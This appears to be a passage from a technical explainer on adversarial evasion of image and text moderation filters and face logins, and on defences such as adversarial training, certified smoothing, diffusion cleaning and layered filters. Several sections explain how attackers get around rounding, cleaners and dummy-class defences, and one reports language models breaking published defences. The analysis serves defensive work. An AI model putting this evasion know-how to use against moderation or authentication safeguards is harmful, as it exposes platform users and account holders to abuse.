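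Adversarial training made the model more vulnerable in 20.5 per cent of evaluations, but 73 per cent of these failures involved attacks that had succeeded less than a fifth of the time before the training. The measure is relative, so a rise in attack success from 2 to 3 per cent counts as a 50 per cent deterioration. Against strong attacks, the best method often stopped more than 60 per cent of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. Most of the methods added a fixed batch of altered pictures to the training data, which is a weaker defence than finding the most damaging alterations anew at each training step. The methods hardly affected accuracy on unaltered pictures, except for one that lowered it by about 4 per cent.

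The results of Serrano, Umlil and Thomas (2026), in *Deepfake detectors are DUMB*, give more cause for concern because the task is closer to moderation. They trained five detectors of manipulated faces on one collection and tested them on that collection and on another:

| Attack, and the training meant to stop it | Test pictures | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Projected gradient descent; training on examples from several surrogates | Same collection | 89.8% | 14.4% |
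| Projected gradient descent; training on examples from several surrogates | Different collection | 66.7% | 54.1% |
| Fast gradient sign method; training on examples from the same model | Different collection | 48.4% | 66.1% |

The attacker used a different detector as the surrogate in the first two rows and the same one in the third. Platforms constantly receive new kinds of picture, so a robustness figure from the training collection may be far too optimistic. Operators can check by testing on recent uploads.

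### What a certificate guarantees

Adversarial training comes with no proof that a better attack won't succeed. Randomised smoothing does provide one, though only for small changes. The filter makes many copies of a picture, adds different random noise to each, classifies them all and returns the most common verdict. If the noise has standard deviation σ and the winning verdict has probability p, no change shorter than

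R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

can reverse it. Here Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve. The length of a change is the square root of the sum of its squared pixel changes. The proof works because a short change barely alters the distribution of noisy copies, whatever the classifier does with them. In practice the filter estimates p from a sample and uses a cautious lower bound, so the guarantee has a small, known chance of being wrong.

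If σ is 0.25, or 64 of 255 brightness levels, and p is 99 per cent, then R is 0.25 × 2.33 = 0.58. Spread evenly over the 10,000 pixels of the toy picture, this comes to 0.0058 per pixel, or about 1.5 levels. For a colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels, with about 150,000 values, it is less than half a level per value. The common budget of 8 levels allows a change about 20 times as large. Stronger noise would extend the guarantee but also hide details that the classifier needs.

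The certificate covers every attack within that distance, including ones that nobody has invented yet. It does not cover a rotation, a crop or a heavy blur, which usually change the pixels much more. It also does not show that the verdict is right, since a filter can certify a wrong decision, such as allowing a banned picture.

Other certified systems limit how much a network's output can change when its input changes. Croce and colleagues tested one called LipSim in their pornography experiment. It recognised between 62 and 66 per cent of the unaltered pictures and about 26 per cent of the altered ones, far fewer than the robust encoder, which has no certificate. The attack probably altered the pictures by much more than LipSim's certificate covers.

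### Cleaning the input

A filter can also try to remove a disguise before classifying the picture. Compression and blurring do this by discarding fine detail. A diffusion model, the kind of network behind many image generators, can add noise to the picture and then reconstruct a clean version. These methods are attractive because they don't require changes to the classifier.

Suppose the toy filter rounds every pixel to the nearest multiple of 0.05. A tiny change to a pixel usually disappears in the rounding, so the gradient is zero and an ordinary gradient attack makes no progress. But an attacker who knows about the rounding can calculate the change as if there were none. A shift of 0.03 then moves about 60 per cent of the pixels to the next multiple, a change of 0.05 each, and leaves the rest unchanged. The average shift is still 0.03, so the score falls by about 3, as it did without rounding.

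Diffusion models are much harder to attack this way, because the attacker has to trace the gradient through many steps that each add randomness. An attack that gets the gradient wrong makes the defence look stronger than it is. *Keep It Real* (2025) first attacked a diffusion cleaner using a second network to approximate its gradient. With a budget of 8 levels, accuracy stayed at 69 per cent, whereas an earlier attack had reduced it to 42 per cent with only 4 levels. The paper then shortened the cleaning to nine steps to calculate the gradient through all of it. This attack took two days on two data-centre processors and cut accuracy from 71 to about 20 per cent.

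Other tests give similar results. *FlowPure* (2025) reports that accuracy fell to 43 per cent on CIFAR-10 and below 17 per cent on CIFAR-100 when the attacker had the gradients of both the classifier and the cleaner. It concludes that none of the cleaning methods it compared was effective against such an attacker. *NADD* (2026) warns that a common shortcut for calculating the gradients can overstate robustness. Its tests used only 512 pictures because full attacks require so much computation.

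An attacker may not need to know which cleaner a platform uses. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, altered pictures to defeat one diffusion cleaner, then tried them unchanged on others that used filtering, compression or diffusion. With a budget of 4 levels, the attack succeeded 80.4 per cent of the time on average. The rate would probably be lower against an unknown filter, because the tests used the same classifier with every cleaner and counted any wrong answer as a success. Still, the result suggests that a platform gains little by keeping its choice of cleaner secret or switching between cleaners at random.

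### Why published defences keep failing

Defences have repeatedly failed when tested, often because they relied on hidden gradients. Zhang and colleagues recount an early study in which researchers evaded all ten detection methods they examined. A later study found that seven of nine defences accepted at a 2018 conference relied on hidden or misleading gradients, and its researchers got around all seven. Another team then broke all thirteen defences it tested, which were published between 2018 and 2020. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) reports that later analysis has shown more than thirty peer-reviewed defences to be ineffective.

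The developer of a defence usually runs the first tests and has little reason to look for an attack that would ruin the result. Some defences also misdirect standard attacks. *New Paradigm of Adversarial Training* (2024) adds a "dummy" class for every real one. The model learns to put altered pictures of dogs in the dummy class for dogs, and in use the system converts that answer back to "dog". A standard attack only pushes a picture out of its real class, so the attack fails if the picture lands in the dummy class. An attacker who knows the scheme can avoid both classes. *Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)* (2026) presents an attack designed for such defences.

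Adaptive attacks also need careful tuning. *Backdoor as Probe* (2026) presents a defence for CLIP that checks for an internal response that reveals altered pictures. The protected model classified 39.6 per cent of altered ImageNet pictures correctly, compared with 0.3 per cent without the defence. Its accuracy fell to 27.2 per cent when the attack also suppressed that response. Giving the suppression ten times as much weight raised accuracy to 34.7 per cent, because the attack became worse at causing errors. A test with only that setting would have overstated the defence's strength.

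For the same reason, a good result from a defence's own developers is best read as an upper limit. *DIGN* (2026), which combines noise with filtering, reports about 76 per cent accuracy on altered CIFAR-10 pictures, roughly the same as the best adversarially trained model in the ranking. Accuracy was almost the same under a gradient attack adapted to the filter as under a search with up to 5,000 queries per picture. This similarity makes it less likely that the defence is merely hiding its gradients, but the gradient attack took only 20 steps from a single starting point.

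Language models may make it cheaper for outsiders to test defences. Carlini and colleagues gave models the paper and code for each published defence and asked them to break it. In the final version of the study, Claude Sonnet 3.5 broke 13 per cent of the real defences and Opus 4 broke 30 per cent. Newer models are much more capable and can probably break more, which helps attackers as well as operators who want to test a defence before buying it.

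### Normalising text

Before scoring a message, a text filter can replace look-alike characters with standard letters, delete invisible characters and change numbers back to the letters they commonly replace. In the earlier toy example, this restores the violent word and the message's score of +2. Unlike cleaning a picture, this can remove the disguise completely, because the set of look-alike characters is finite and an operator can list them.

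The list of substitutions has to suit the language. Converting every Cyrillic letter to a Latin one would make ordinary Russian unreadable to the filter, so it might be better to convert only words that mix the two alphabets. Undoing substitutions can also turn a harmless product code into a swear word.

Normalisation does not help against slang, euphemisms or the scattered words that Yang and colleagues highlighted in hotel reviews, because these already use standard characters. Analysing a screenshot would reveal the highlighting, but would also expose the filter to image-based attacks.

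### Watching for repeated attempts

An attacker who learns from a filter's answers has to submit many versions of the same item. The defence described in *Blacklight* stores a short fingerprint of every submission and checks it for overlaps with earlier fingerprints. Because it compares submissions from all accounts, an attacker can't escape it by opening new accounts.

Some attacks don't produce this pattern. An attacker who prepares a picture on a surrogate may submit it only once. The face reconstruction by Kim and colleagues used 100 queries per victim, but these could show 100 different people. The system would therefore have to count attempts against the victim's account instead of looking for similar pictures. An attacker can also crop or recolour each version to change its fingerprint, much as uploaders evade a perceptual hash.

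Honest users also submit similar items, such as ten photos of the same birthday cake. An operator can reduce false alarms by acting only when someone repeatedly submits slightly changed versions of an item the filter has blocked. Giving slower or less detailed answers is also milder than closing the account.

### Two filters that each miss 30 per cent

Alecci and colleagues recommend using commercial moderation services as one layer among several. The benefit depends on whether the layers fail on the same inputs. Suppose two filters each miss 30 per cent of altered pictures, and the platform blocks anything that either one flags. If their errors are independent, both miss 0.3 × 0.3 = 9 per cent. If every alteration that beats one also beats the other, both miss 30 per cent, and the second filter adds nothing. In general, the share that gets through is

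0.09 + 0.21ρ,

where ρ is the correlation between the two filters' errors. A correlation of 0.5 gives 19.5 per cent.

An attacker can make two filters more likely to fail together by optimising one picture against both. An operator who measures the correlation between their failures on pictures made to beat only one filter will therefore overestimate how much protection the pair provides.

Croce and colleagues tested such a pair. They combined a detector based on their robust encoder with the one that the makers of LAION-5B, a huge collection of captioned pictures, used to remove pornography. The pair rejected a picture if either detector did:

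| | Plain unsafe pictures caught | Altered unsafe pictures caught | Plain harmless pictures passed | Altered harmless pictures passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **LAION detector** | 99.6% | 28.2% | 98.2% | 13.1% |
| **Robust encoder** | 98.4% | 82.8% | 92.2% | 56.4% |
| **Both** | 99.8% | 91.0% | 89.6% | 9.3% |

The two detectors missed 71.8 and 17.2 per cent of the altered unsafe pictures. If their errors had been independent, 12.3 per cent would have got past both, but 9 per cent did. Each detector was tested on its own altered version of a picture, and the picture counted as missed only if each version got past its detector. A real uploader would need a single version that gets past both, which should be harder. But an attacker with full knowledge of the LAION detector could beat it every time, and the pair would then be no better than the robust encoder alone.

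Two image models trained on similar photographs are likely to share weaknesses. A check is more independent if it uses information that the alteration doesn't change. Changing a picture's pixels does not change the age of the account that posts it, the number of similar posts the account made that day or the website the account links to. An attacker can buy an old account, but that is a separate expense.

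Human reviewers can also recognise a disguise, but they may never see an item that the filter confidently scores as safe. Reviewing a random sample avoids this problem. If moderators look at 1 per cent of all posts, they have a 1 per cent chance of seeing any single disguised post, but an 87 per cent chance of seeing at least one of 200 disguised advertisements, and they can then search for the others.

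At a login, a second factor such as a PIN can serve the same purpose. Suppose an impostor has a 10 per cent chance of passing the face check and, independently, a 5 per cent chance of knowing the PIN. If the system requires both, the impostor gets in 0.5 per cent of the time. But many phones accept a PIN instead of a face, so the impostor needs only one of the two and gets in 14.5 per cent of the time, more often than with the face check alone.

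### Options for platforms, logins and devices

| | Platform | Login | Filter on a device |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Time to decide** | At upload and again later | At once | As the page or message opens |
| **Secrecy of the model** | Possible, unless the platform uses a public model | Possible on a server | Not possible for long |
| **Independent checks** | Account history, user reports, human review | Second factor, limit on attempts | Web address, page text, a parent's approval |
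| **Correcting an error** | Remove or restore the post | Lock the account, reverse a payment if possible | Unblock the item, but nobody can undo what a child has seen |

A platform has the most options because it keeps the upload and can scan it again whenever it gets a better model. An uploader who wants a post to stay up therefore has to get past future filters as well as the present one. Cloaked photographs fail because they too can be scanned again with later models. Later checks don't help people who have already seen the post, so it makes sense to delay the spread of doubtful material until a second check is complete.

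A bank must decide at login whether it has the right person, but it can limit what a face alone unlocks. For example, it can show the balance but require a second factor for a payment to a new recipient. Liveness detection adds another check at the sensor, though an attacker may be able to get past that too.

The maker of a device filter should assume that attackers have the model, so adversarial training is more useful than hidden gradients or a secret cleaning step. Regular updates force publishers to redo their disguises, but publishers can test against each new version as soon as it appears. A parental control can also block unfamiliar sites until a parent approves them, which makes the image model less important but gives the parent more work.

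### Who pays for a stricter threshold

The simplest response to evasion is to block more, but this also blocks more harmless material, as the pair of detectors tested by Croce and colleagues shows. Suppose a platform receives a million pictures a day, 1 per cent of them unsafe, and uploaders have altered 1 per cent of the unsafe ones. About 111 unsafe pictures get through with the LAION detector alone, compared with about 29 with both detectors. But the number of harmless pictures blocked rises from about 18,000 to 103,000, or roughly 1,000 more for each additional unsafe picture caught.

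If uploaders had altered half of the unsafe pictures, the pair would catch about 3,150 more of them but flag 27 more harmless pictures for each one. The right setting therefore depends on how common disguises are, which few operators know. A platform can soften the trade-off by sending pictures to a moderator when only one detector flags them, but in this example that would mean around 100,000 reviews a day. Perceptual hashes have a similar problem, since looser matching flags many more harmless pictures.

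At a login, a stricter threshold is a higher one, which rejects the owner more often. Suppose the owner's scores on the face reader that accepts similarities of at least 0.4 follow a bell curve around 0.7 with a standard deviation of 0.1. The reader then rejects the owner about once in 740 attempts. Raising the threshold to 0.5 increases this to about once in 44, or 17 times as often. An impostor who starts at 0.1 then has to turn the embedding by 24 degrees instead of 18, which makes the attack about a third harder by this measure.
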